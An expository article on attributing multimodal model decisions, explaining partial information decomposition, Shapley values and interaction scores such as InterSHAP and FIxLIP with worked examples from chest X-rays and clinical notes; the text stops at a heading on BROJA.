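# Attributing multimodal model decisions when inputs overlap or work only in combination

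## What do redundant, unique and synergistic mean for a model with two inputs?

Attribution methods try to establish which parts of a model's input account for its output. When a model takes inputs of different kinds, such as an image and a text, it is hard to define each input's share of the output if the two carry the same content or if neither is useful without the other. Partial information decomposition (PID), a framework from information theory, addresses both cases by splitting the information that several variables give about another variable into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed it as a general tool, useful, for example, for studying how several neurons together encode a stimulus. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to models that combine images, text and sound.

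A hospital model might take a chest X-ray and a clinical note and output yes or no. In *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026) present a similar system that predicts deaths in intensive care and 25 clinical conditions from X-rays, notes and structured records such as vital signs. They observe that most earlier systems merge all inputs into a single internal representation, which makes it difficult to tell whether a prediction came from one input, an interaction between inputs or a spurious correlation.

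A "yes" from the hospital model could arise in at least three ways.

When two inputs are redundant, either one may be enough for the decision, as when an X-ray shows fluid around a lung and the note mentions the fluid. In *Guided Co-Attention with Adaptive Gating for Multimodal Medical Data Fusion*, Raju, Siddappa and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on chest radiographs paired with the radiologist's written findings about each one. Because the text describes the image, much of the information that separates a normal case from an abnormal one appears in both inputs.

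A model's decision may depend on only one of its inputs. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs. A medical language model that received no image, and so could only answer from the wording of the question, got 55.3% right, outscoring two of the systems that received the image.

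Information is synergistic when the two inputs answer a question only in combination, such as whether a film and a note concern the same side of the body. Neither a note about a left shoulder nor a film of a right shoulder is wrong by itself; the error is the mismatch between them. In *Detecting Laterality Errors in Combined Radiographic Studies*, Weng, Chou and colleagues (2025) found 120 left-right errors in 10,000 real radiology reports. They compared each report's text with the physician's order, not with the image, and also looked for contradictions within the text.

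### Measuring information in bits

The entropy of a variable Y, written H(Y), measures how uncertain Y is. It is the average of log2(1/p) over the possible outcomes, in bits, where p is the probability of each outcome. If Y is whether a patient has pneumonia, and half of all patients have it, H(Y) = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. If every patient has it, H(Y) is 0 because Y is certain.

Mutual information is the average drop in that uncertainty for someone who learns another variable X:

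I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Here H(Y|X) is the entropy of Y that remains, on average, after learning X. Say that half the patients have pneumonia and that a reading of the scan is right nine times in ten, whichever the truth. The remaining entropy is 0.1 × log2(10) + 0.9 × log2(1/0.9), or about 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits. The scan therefore gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about the diagnosis. (Ninety per cent accuracy removes only a little over half of the uncertainty, which is worth remembering when comparing bits with accuracies.)

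Conditional mutual information, I(X1;Y|X2) = H(Y|X2) − H(Y|X1,X2), is the information X1 adds about Y when X2 is already known. If the note repeats the reading of the scan, it adds 0 bits to the scan, although on its own it would give 0.531. If instead the note and the scan together always determine the diagnosis, the note adds the remaining 0.469 bits. How much the note contributes therefore depends on what is already known, so no single one of these figures measures it.

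### Four components, three equations

In the vocabulary of PID, the inputs whose contributions are in question are the sources, X1 and X2, and the variable they inform about is the target, Y. Williams and Beer divide the total, I(X1,X2;Y), into four components:

- redundant information, R, which either source gives alone;
- unique information, U1, which X1 gives and X2 does not;
- unique information, U2, which X2 gives and X1 does not;
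- synergistic information, S, which is available only from the two sources together.

Three equations bind the components to ordinary mutual informations:

I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

The equations for single sources have no synergy term because a single source cannot supply synergy. In Williams and Beer's scheme, no component can be negative, so each can be read as an amount of information. Swapping the target with one of the sources generally changes the components.

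Subtracting the second equation from the third gives I(X1;Y|X2) = U1 + S. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026), an analysis of models that answer questions about images, uses this relation as a consistency check. Auditors are likely to ask how much the image adds once the text is known, and I(X1;Y|X2) measures this. It combines information found only in the image with information available only from the image and text together. The plain mutual information I(X1;Y) instead combines the image's unique information with the redundant information.

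Could some cleverer combination of mutual informations separate all four? No. As Tian and Shamai (2025), in *Broadcast Channel Cooperative Gain*, put it, there are three linear equations for four quantities. Once someone chooses a value for R, the rest follows:

U1 = I(X1;Y) − R

U2 = I(X2;Y) − R

S = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y) + R

If R rises by a tenth of a bit, all three equations still hold as long as S rises by the same amount and U1 and U2 each fall by it. The components cannot be negative, so R cannot exceed the information the weaker source gives, but this usually leaves a range of possible values. Choosing one requires a redundancy measure, a formula for R that does not follow from the three equations. Williams and Beer proposed one along with the framework, and it proved much more contentious than the framework itself. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*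 (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) counts at least 19 approaches to date and no consensus.

What the mutual informations do fix is a difference:

I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y) = R − S

This is the co-information. It is positive when redundancy is larger and negative when synergy is larger. Before 2010 it was the usual gauge of both effects at once, as *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) recounts, and Williams and Beer showed that it nets one against the other. (They work with interaction information, which for three variables is the same quantity with the opposite sign, S − R.)

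### The components in worked examples

In the examples that follow, every independent bit is a fair coin flip, so it has an entropy of 1 bit.

**Two identical copies.** Let X1 = X2 = Y. In the hospital example, the scan shows whether the patient has pneumonia, the note records it without error, and the target is pneumonia. Either source removes all the uncertainty, so I(X1;Y) = 1 and I(X2;Y) = 1. Having both removes no more, so I(X1,X2;Y) = 1 as well. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives U2 + S = 0. Neither term can be negative, so both are 0. Subtracting the second equation from the third shows in the same way that U1 = 0. Therefore R = 1, which means the one bit of information is entirely redundant.

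**A target that equals one source.** Let Y = X1, and let X2 be an unrelated coin flip. For example, the scan shows the pneumonia and the note records something irrelevant to it. Then I(X1;Y) = 1, I(X2;Y) = 0 and I(X1,X2;Y) = 1. The second equation gives R + U2 = 0, so both are 0, and the first equation then gives U1 = 1. This accounts for the entire joint total, so synergy is 0 and the one bit of information is unique to X1.

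In the **exclusive-or** case, X1 and X2 are independent, and Y is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. This is the wrong-side problem, with left and right equally common in the film and in the note. For someone who sees only the film, the note is equally likely to agree or disagree, so I(X1;Y) = 0, and likewise I(X2;Y) = 0. Someone who sees both knows the answer, so I(X1,X2;Y) = 1. The first two equations force R, U1 and U2 to be 0, which leaves S = 1. Liardi and colleagues give the example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it.

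None of these three cases needed a redundancy measure, because ruling out negative components was enough to replace the missing equation. It is rarely enough for real data, and it already falls short in an example that Griffith and Koch (2012) built in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* by combining the copy and the exclusive-or.

**One shared bit and one exclusive-or bit.** Each source now has a letter and a digit. The letter is the same in both sources, and the digits are independent of the letter and of each other. The target consists of the shared letter and the exclusive-or of the two digits. In hospital terms, the film and the note both show whether there is pneumonia, and each also indicates a side. The target is then both whether there is pneumonia and whether the sides match.

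The eight equally likely combinations (two letters, two digits in X1, two digits in X2) produce four equally likely targets, so H(Y) = 2 bits. X1 alone reveals the letter but leaves even odds on the target's digit, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so I(X1;Y) = 2 − 1 = 1. By symmetry, I(X2;Y) = 1. Both sources together determine the target, so I(X1,X2;Y) = 2. The co-information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

The target has one bit that either source gives alone and one bit that only the pair gives, so the inputs both overlap and interact despite the zero, which could be misread as the absence of both. Griffith and Koch point out that the two effects cancel for every value of the target, so the zero does not come from averaging over different kinds of case.

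The problem gets worse when this example is compared with another of theirs, in which X1 and X2 are independent bits and the target is the pair (X1, X2). Each source gives 1 bit about the target and the two together give 2, the same three numbers as before. Intuitively, though, this target holds one unique bit from each source and no redundancy or synergy.

| Example | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) | Co-information | R | U1 | U2 | S |
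|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target equals X1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared bit plus exclusive-or bit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the last two rows, the equations permit any R from 0 to 1, with S = R and U1 = U2 = 1 − R. The table lists the components that match Griffith and Koch's intuition, but some redundancy measures give different ones for the two separate bits. The sources have a bit in common in one system and nothing in common in the other. The three equations have no term for how the sources relate to each other, so they can't determine whether sources that provide equal amounts of information about the target provide the same information.

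### What the inputs reveal and what they do

Applying these terms to a model requires choosing a target, and studies choose different ones. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) takes the answer to a test question as the target, with the image and the text as sources. Its decomposition therefore describes the test, including whether someone could answer a question from the image alone or the text alone. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, take the model's own prediction as the target and compute the components without using correct answers. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, use both kinds of target and report the decomposition of a dataset separately from that of a model's predictions.

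The results can differ greatly depending on whether the target is the model's output or the correct answer. When Lotfinia and colleagues tested LLaVA-Med-7B, every answer it gave was Yes, whatever the radiograph. With its output as the target, H(Y) and all four components are therefore 0. Yet the radiographs were informative about the correct answers. Simple classifiers using only the images reached a balanced accuracy of 68.5% on questions about whether a finding was present, where a constant answer scores 50%.

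Even when the target is the model's output, a component describes a pattern across many cases, not what an input does to the output. *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition (2019)* states that the words "source" and "target" carry no assumption about causal direction. Suppose a hospital's notes and scans always agree, and a model uses the scan and ignores the note. The scan alone, the note alone and the two together each give 1 bit about the model's output, so there is one redundant bit, as in the copy example. A model that used the note and ignored the scan would, on the same patients, have the same three information values and the same four components.

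Telling these two models apart requires changing one input while holding the other fixed. Lotfinia and colleagues did this with their radiographs, keeping the question the same and swapping in another patient's image. One general-purpose model, Gemma-4-26B, changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the new image had the opposite label for the finding in question, and 22.3% when it had the same label. So the image affects that model's output, and partly in the right direction. The swap can't show whether the question's wording already carried some of the same information about the answer, which requires statistics from many cases.

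## What can Shapley values and interaction scores separate?

Lotfinia and colleagues held a question fixed and swapped the radiograph, which is one form of attribution by removal. An auditor removes an input, or replaces it with something uninformative, and runs the model again. With two inputs, there are four possible runs: v(both) is the output with both inputs, v(1) and v(2) are the outputs with only the first or only the second, and v(none) is the output with neither. The output can be a probability, a raw score or the accuracy over a whole test set.

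### Shapley values and the interaction term

What input 1 contributes depends on whether input 2 is already there. Alone, it changes the output by v(1) − v(none). On top of input 2, it changes the output by v(both) − v(2). The Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a payout among cooperating players, is the average of these two effects:

φ1 = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(2)]

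φ2 = ½[v(2) − v(none)] + ½[v(both) − v(1)]

Adding the two lines gives v(both) − v(none), so the credits account for the whole change in output. *SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) gives the usual argument for this rule, which is that only this rule satisfies four conditions. The conditions are that the credits sum to the total change, interchangeable inputs get equal credit, an input that adds the same amount whatever else is present gets that amount, and an input's credit for the sum of two models is the sum of its credits for each model.

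The interaction term is the difference between the effect of input 1 with input 2 present and its effect alone:

Δ = v(both) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none)

Swapping the inputs leaves Δ unchanged. Δ is positive when the inputs' combined effect is larger than the sum of their solo effects, and negative when it is smaller. Substituting Δ into the first formula gives φ1 = v(1) − v(none) + ½Δ, so an input's Shapley value is its solo effect plus half the interaction.

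### Four models, three results

Suppose a film and a note both show fluid around a patient's left lung, and the note also mentions a fever. Four simple models add points for these facts, and each outputs 0 when given neither input.

- **Either suffices:** one point if the film or the note shows fluid.
- **Both needed:** one point if the film and the note concern the same side.
- **Additive:** one point for fluid in the film and one for fever in the note.
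- **One part of each kind:** one point for fluid in either input, and one for matching sides.

| Model | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(both) | φ1 | φ2 | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | +1 |
| Additive | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One part of each kind | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Shapley values alone cannot distinguish "either suffices" from "both needed", but the sign of the interaction can. Nothing in the table separates the additive model from the mixed model, which has a part of each kind. The two models give the same results in all four runs, so no formula that uses only those runs could separate them. The difference would matter in a hospital, since a note about the wrong side would lower the mixed model's score by a point and leave the additive model's score at 2. Two opposite effects can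 cancel in a single signed number, which is also why the co-information was zero for a shared bit plus an exclusive-or bit.

For one choice of v, the interaction term actually is the co-information with its sign reversed. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*, value a set of inputs by how far it lowers a predictor's loss, and train a separate predictor for each set. They note that under cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the right answer), and with the best possible predictors, the average value of a set is its mutual information with the target. In terms of the four components, the interaction and the Shapley value of X1 are then:

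Δ = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y) = S − R

φ1 = ½I(X1;Y) + ½I(X1;Y|X2) = ½(R + U1) + ½(U1 + S) = U1 + ½(R + S)

The Shapley value includes the sum of redundancy and synergy, while the interaction is the difference between them. Together, the Shapley values and the interaction are equivalent to the three mutual informations, so splitting them into four components still requires a redundancy measure.

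### Scores for whole inputs

In *Does My Multimodal Model Learn Cross-modal Interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) asked whether interactions improve a model's performance at all. Their tool, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive function projection), replaces the model with an additive version of itself. It averages the output for a given text over all the images in the dataset, averages the output for a given image over all the texts, adds the two averages and subtracts the overall mean. The original output minus this additive version is exactly Δ, if removing an input means averaging over every possible replacement. On seven image-and-text classification tasks, removing this difference often reduced performance little or not at all, even for expressive models. EMAP yields one figure for a whole dataset, requires labeled data, and misses any interaction that changes the outputs without changing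 the predicted class.

Hu and colleagues' SHAPE scores also use performance, but keep the sign. In them, v is the model's accuracy and Δ is the score for cooperation between inputs. Take a perfect yes-or-no classifier on balanced data, where guessing is right half the time. Its cooperation score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 if either input alone is enough, and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5 if it needs both.

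MM-SHAP (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) measures how much a model uses its image and text inputs, without using accuracy. It computes a Shapley value for every image patch and every piece of text, adds up the absolute values within each input, and reports each input's share of the total. For all four models in the table above, the image and the text would each get 50%. MM-SHAP can show that a model makes little use of its images, but the shares combine the effects each input has alone with the effects of interactions.

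Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, report the interaction separately. Their score, InterSHAP, uses the model's class probabilities and needs no correct answers. For two inputs it works out as

InterSHAP = |Δ| / (|v(1) − v(none)| + |v(2) − v(none)| + |Δ|)

where each difference is first averaged over the dataset. Applied to the four models, the formula gives 33% for "either suffices", 100% for "both needed" and 0% for the other two. The absolute value discards the sign, so redundancy registers as a moderate amount of interaction.

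The same thing happened in their experiments. They generated synthetic datasets of 20,000 cases, with about 100 features per input. The information was in one input, in both inputs, only in their combination, or nowhere. They trained a small network on each dataset and compared several scores. The figures for EMAP and SHAPE are in points of F1, a measure of classification performance.

| Score | One input only | Combination only | Both inputs | No information |
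|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP (%) | 0.2 | 98.0 | 38.6 | 57.8 |
| EMAP (loss when interactions go) | 0 | 43.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| SHAPE (cooperation) | 16.5 | 27.6 | −47.1 | 15.1 |

InterSHAP does well at the extremes. Its score of 38.6% for redundant inputs is close to the 33% of a pure "either suffices" model, and only SHAPE's negative score distinguishes this redundancy as the opposite of synergy. Wenderoth and colleagues did not predict a value here, because the network could have used one input or both. On the data without information, the network still combined its inputs, though this did not help it. A high InterSHAP score therefore means that the inputs interact in producing the output, but their combination may not be informative about the right answer.

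The score averages interactions across cases before taking the absolute value, so a positive interaction in one case can cancel a negative one in another. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this order to avoid inflating the score, and they also offer a version for single cases. The score also relies on pairs of inputs. It fell from 98.0% to 88.8% when a task required three inputs together, and to 64.1% when it required four, even though the tasks were still purely synergistic.

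The interaction score also depends on whether the output is measured in log-odds or probabilities. Suppose a model starts from even odds of pneumonia and adds 2 to the log-odds for a suspicious film and 2 for a suspicious note. The model is additive in log-odds, so on that scale Δ = 4 − 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. As probabilities, the outputs are 0.982 with both inputs, 0.881 with either alone and 0.5 with neither, so Δ = −0.28 and InterSHAP is 27%. If the model starts from log-odds of −4 instead, the same two additions give Δ = +0.28 on the probability scale, although the model is still additive in log-odds.

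This complicates a recent use of InterSHAP as evidence of synergy. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method meant to make models combine their inputs more. The method raised InterSHAP from 5.2% to 10.3% on CREMA-D, a set of clips of actors expressing emotions. But its default fusion step adds a linear score from the sound to a linear score from the video, so the two inputs don't interact until the model converts the class scores to probabilities. Some or all of the rise could therefore come from a change in the model's confidence.

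### Patches and words

Removing smaller pieces of the inputs can expose effects that cancel when whole inputs are removed. In the mixed model above, the fluid in the film and the fluid in the note have an interaction of −1, and the two indications of side have an interaction of +1. An auditor who could remove these pieces separately would see that the model is not additive.

*MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) computes an interaction for every pair of an image patch and a text token (a word or part of one). The effect of a pair depends on which other patches and tokens are present, so the method averages Δ over subsets of the rest. With 49 patches and 10 tokens, an exact calculation would need about 2^59 (6 × 10^17) masked inputs. The method samples 128 subsets instead, which takes 70 seconds per case on a laptop. It then adds up the positive and negative interactions separately and reports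 the positive sum as a share of their combined magnitude, called the synergy ratio. The mixed model would have a ratio of 0.5, because its positive and negative interactions each have a magnitude of one point.

Keeping separate positive and negative totals avoids the cancellation as long as the opposite effects belong to different pairs. But a negative interaction is still ambiguous. Wang and Wang interpret it as "conflict or redundancy", which covers both a patch that contradicts a word and a patch that repeats it. In one of their examples, a model is asked "Are both dogs white?" about a photograph of a white dog and a brown dog. It correctly answers no, with positive interactions totalling 32.74 and negative ones totalling 46.64. Wang and Wang suggest that the negative interactions with the white dog filtered out evidence for a yes. This is plausible, but it is based on looking at the picture,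 since the sign alone doesn't distinguish conflict from redundancy.

A different average, the weighted Banzhaf interaction, gives more control over which masked inputs count. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, apply it to encoders such as CLIP, which turn an image and a caption into two vectors and score how well they match. Their method, FIxLIP, has three steps:

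1. It masks the image and the caption at random, keeping each patch or token with probability p, and records the matching score each time.
2. It approximates these scores with a constant, one term for each patch or token present, and one term for each pair present.
3. It chooses the terms that minimise the squared error, and the pair terms are the interactions.

If each part of the input is kept with probability p, every mask has equal weight at p = 0.5, and most of the input usually remains at p = 0.7. Shapley values instead give nearly empty inputs as much total weight as nearly complete ones. Because CLIP encodes images and text separately, Baniecki and colleagues could also pair every masked image with every masked caption, which made the calculation 5 to 20 times faster.

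Baniecki and colleagues tested whether explanations could link words to the right objects in an image assembled from four pictures. With all four objects named in the text, plain Shapley values scored 0.37, FIxLIP at p = 0.7 scored 0.85, and a rival method, XCLIP, scored 0.92. Random explanations score 0.25. However, XCLIP omits the effects of individual patches and tokens, as well as interactions within the image or within the text, and it performed poorly when they deleted patches and tokens in the order of importance it assigned. In one example, FIxLIP's strongest interaction linked the token "doll" to a patch showing the printed word "dollar", so the model had matched the image and the text for the wrong reason.

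The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. An image of 196 patches with 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, and FIxLIP often calculates scores for only the most promising ones. It also scores nothing larger than a pair, so it has no separate term for an effect that requires a patch and two words. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the framework to BiomedCLIP, an encoder for medical images and text, and is also limited to pairs.

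### Interactions in predicting glioma survival

Researchers often credit a combined model's accuracy to interactions it has learned. Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, using data on gliomas, the most common primary malignant brain tumours. They had microscope slides, RNA profiles and survival records for 575 patients, 195 of whom had died. Separate encoders turned the slides and RNA profiles into vectors, which four fusion networks of different designs each combined into a risk score. To remove an input, Swift and colleagues replaced its vector with the dataset mean. They applied InterSHAP to the logarithm of the risk because effects that the network adds together are multiplied in the risk itself.

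The C-index in their results is the probability that a model puts two random patients in the right order of survival.

| Fusion design | C-index | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | 0.636 | 4.82 |
| Cross-attention | 0.814 | 3.03 |
| Bilinear | 0.819 | 3.72 |
| Gated | 0.807 | 4.45 |

Slides accounted for 37 to 44% of the output and RNA for 52 to 60%. Even the bilinear network, which multiplies slide features by RNA features, was nearly additive by this measure. Swift and colleagues conclude that the better networks gained by using each input more effectively, not by finding patterns across the two.

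The finding that interactions are small is the stronger part of this result, but the paper's formulas have a problem. They add the interaction to Shapley values that already contain it, which would give a pure "both needed" model a score of 33%. Swift and colleagues report 99.7% for a synthetic exclusive-or, so their code probably follows Wenderoth and colleagues' definition instead. If it does not, the glioma figures would roughly double, to about 10% at most. Swift and colleagues also point out that encoding the slides and the RNA separately may have removed interactions before the fusion step. A small Δ could also result from larger positive and negative effects that offset each other in the same patient.

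Their claim that better models interact less is weaker, because it rests on four networks and a test set of 115 patients. Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*, show how much test set size matters. They trained models from 15 random starting points, with and without an objective meant to encourage synergy, and compared their InterSHAP scores. The objective raised the score from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour dataset with 1,058 test cases (p = 0.018), and from 1.34% to 2.54% on hospital records with 3,262 (p = 0.003). On a sentiment dataset with 686 test cases and a sarcasm dataset with 138, the estimates were too noisy to compare methods.

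Swift and colleagues' test set is smaller than all of these. When they resampled it, the gap between concatenation and cross-attention persisted (1.79 points, 95% interval 0.46 to 3.12), but the gap between concatenation and gated fusion did not. Chandy and colleagues warn that Shapley values can also vary considerably with the training data when inputs are redundant, and they attach an uncertainty interval to each value.

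### What should replace a missing input?

Every score so far depends on outputs for incomplete inputs, and most networks need a replacement for whatever is missing. The choice of replacement can affect the score more than the differences between models do. For the cross-attention network, Swift and colleagues measured an interaction of 3.03% when they replaced missing vectors with the dataset mean, 3.51% when they shuffled vectors between patients, and 12.13% when they used zeros. They attribute the higher score to zeros lying outside the network's training data, where its behaviour may have little to do with how it treats real patients.

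Zeros are still a common replacement for missing inputs. MultiSHAP replaces image patches with zeros and missing text with a mask token. Hu and colleagues use zeros when one input is missing but not when both are, because the model would then make the same prediction for every example, and that prediction would depend on chance in training. They instead set v(none) to the accuracy of always guessing the most common class, which is more stable but is not an output of the model under study.

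**The dataset mean** keeps each feature within its usual range, but the combination may not resemble any real case. The average of many chest films, for example, is a blur. If half the films show a left shoulder and half show a right one, the mean shows neither. The model's output for an average input also generally differs from its average output over real inputs.

**Random noise** destroys an image's content without favouring black or grey. But a network trained on photographs may respond to noise as an unusual texture rather than as missing information.

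The amount of input masked also affects how faithful an explanation is. Baniecki and colleagues found that explanations fitted at p = 0.7 were more faithful when less than half of the input was removed, and explanations fitted at p = 0.3 were more faithful when more than half was removed. They recommend a large p to keep inputs close to normal, because heavy masking makes images unrecognisable and captions ambiguous.

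**Shuffling** replaces an input with a real one from another case, so each input is realistic even if the pair is not. For example, an X-ray of a right shoulder may be paired with a note about a left one, and a model that checks for contradictions will react to the mismatch. The result also depends on which case supplies the replacement. Hu and colleagues show that swaps within a class and swaps between classes change accuracy in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel in an overall average. They recommend reporting the two kinds of swap separately, much as Lotfinia and colleagues did with X-rays of the same and the opposite label.

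**Conditional resampling** avoids contradictions by drawing the replacement from cases that fit the remaining input. But when inputs are correlated, it can give credit to an input the model ignores and produce a nonzero Δ even if the inputs don't interact in the model. The earlier model, which uses the scan and ignores a note that always agrees with it, shows how this happens. Its output is 1 for pneumonia, which half of the patients have. For a patient with pneumonia, v(both) and v(scan) are 1. If the auditor replaces the scan with a random one, v(note) and v(none) both average 0.5, so the note gets no credit and Δ = 0. If the replacement has to fit the note, it always shows pneumonia, and v(note) rises to 1. The ignored note then gets the same credit as the scan, 0.25 each, and Δ = −0.5.

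Retraining a predictor for each set of inputs, as Chandy and colleagues do, removes the need for artificial inputs. However, the resulting values describe what the inputs reveal about the target, not how the original model uses them, because a new predictor that receives only the notes will learn to use them even if the original model never did.

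## How do the competing measures define redundancy?

The three equations do not determine redundancy, so each measure adds its own definition of when two inputs give the same information. Most of the disagreement between the measures shows up in the earlier example of two separate bits, where X1 and X2 are independent and the target is the pair (X1, X2). The literature calls this example the two-bit copy, which is different from the example of two identical copies. In a hospital, the film could show whether there is fluid around a lung, the note could record whether the patient has a fever, and the target would be both findings. The equations allow any redundancy from 0 to 1 bit in this example.

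### Taking the smaller amount

Williams and Beer's own measure, I_min, treats each outcome of the target separately. It starts from the information that a source gives about one outcome y:

I(X;Y=y) = Σx p(x|y) log2[p(y|x) / p(y)]

This is how much the source raises the probability of y, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the cases in which y is true. I_min takes the smaller of the two sources' figures for each outcome and averages over the outcomes:

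I_min = Σy p(y) min{I(X1;Y=y), I(X2;Y=y)}

The intuition is that if both sources give at least half a bit about an outcome, they have half a bit in common. Minimum mutual information (MMI), which Barrett proposed for variables with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, applies the same idea after averaging:

R = min{I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)}

MMI and I_min can differ. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have pneumonia, a fracture or neither. The film shows only whether there is pneumonia, and the note records only whether there is a fracture. Each source gives 0.918 bits about the diagnosis on average, so MMI is 0.918 bits. But if the patient has pneumonia, the film gives log2(3) = 1.585 bits, while the note gives only 0.585 bits by ruling out a fracture. The smaller figure is also 0.585 bits for each of the other two diagnoses, so I_min is 0.585 bits.

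Both measures are easy to compute, work for any number of sources and never produce a negative component. When the sources are Gaussian and the target is a single number, they also give the same results as BROJA. MMI is the largest redundancy possible without making a component negative. It therefore always leaves the weaker source with no unique information, so an audit that uses it can never show that the image and the text each contribute unique information.

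In the two-bit copy, each source alone raises the probability of the true outcome from 1/4 to 1/2, a gain of one bit of information. Both measures therefore give one bit of redundancy, one bit of synergy and no unique information.

### The dispute over the two-bit copy

Harder and colleagues rejected that answer in *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012). The fluid and the fever are unrelated, so the film and the note give different information, even though the amounts are equal. Learning that X1 = 0 leaves the outcomes (0,0) and (0,1), while learning that X2 = 0 leaves (0,0) and (1,0). Each source halves the possibilities but shifts the probabilities in a different direction, and Williams and Beer's minimum compares only the sizes of the shifts.

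Harder and colleagues proposed a further requirement, the identity property. When the target is the pair (X1, X2), redundancy should equal I(X1;X2), the mutual information between the sources. Ince later suggested a weaker version, which requires only that redundancy be zero for this target if the sources are independent.

Their own measure compares the directions in which the two sources shift the probabilities for Y. For each reading of X1, it takes the resulting probabilities for Y and finds the closest match among mixtures of the probabilities that readings of X2 produce. It calculates how much information about Y this match retains, repeats the process with the sources swapped, and takes the smaller result. In the two-bit copy, the closest match to "(0,0) or (0,1)" gives all four outcomes equal probability, which retains no information about Y, so redundancy is 0.

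Liardi and colleagues recount Finn and Lizier's argument for a redundancy above zero. An information measure should not depend on what the outcomes are called, and if the four outcomes are called A, B, C and D, nothing suggests that the target has two separate parts. If the outcome is A, each source has ruled out the same share of the probability that it was something else. As Finn and Lizier put it, independent sources can therefore "happen to provide the same [probability mass] exclusions" about whether the outcome is A.

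Renaming the outcomes doesn't settle the matter, though. X1 = 0 still rules out C and D, and X2 = 0 still rules out B and D. The measures that give zero here, including BROJA, don't depend on the names either. The measures differ in whether they require the sources to give the same information about the whole target or only about whether the actual outcome occurred. An auditor who wants to know whether the note could replace the film needs the first kind of measure, because a record of the fever gives no information about the fluid.

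### When can one source replace another?

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, made this question of replacement precise using decision problems. An agent observes one source, chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on the action and the target. X1 has unique information if, in at least one such problem, the best strategy based on X1 yields a higher reward than the best strategy based on X2. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) presents this as a challenge to Alice, who must be able to prove that her variable has information the other lacks. In the two-bit copy, anyone with the film can win every bet on the fluid, and anyone with the note can win every bet on the fever, so both sources have unique information.

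Nobody can check every possible decision problem, but a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell provides an equivalent test. X2 is a *garbling* of X1 if some random rule k turns readings of X1 into readings that relate to the target exactly as X2 does:

p(x2|y) = Σx1 k(x2|x1) p(x1|y)

Suppose a film reading is right nine times in ten, and a clerk miscopies one reading in ten. The copy is then right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. A blood test that is right 82% of the time, whatever the true answer is, also counts as a garbling of the film reading, even though the clerk played no part in it. The rule only has to reproduce how the source relates to the target.

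Blackwell's theorem states that X2 is a garbling of X1 if and only if using X2 never gives a higher expected reward than using X1 in any decision problem. This ranking of sources is called the Blackwell order. Kolchinsky (2019), in *A novel approach to multivariate redundancy and synergy*, stresses that it is stricter than a comparison of mutual information. A garbling never has more mutual information than the original, but a source with less mutual information need not be a garbling. If the note in the two-bit copy sometimes got the fever wrong, it would give less information than the film, but it would not be a garbling of the film because it would still be the only source on the fever. Many pairs of sources therefore cannot be ranked by the Blackwell order.

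A redundancy measure has the Blackwell property if it gives a source zero unique information exactly when that source is a garbling of the other. I_min and MMI lack this property because, on the two-bit copy, they give both sources zero unique information even though neither is a garbling of the other.

### BROJA

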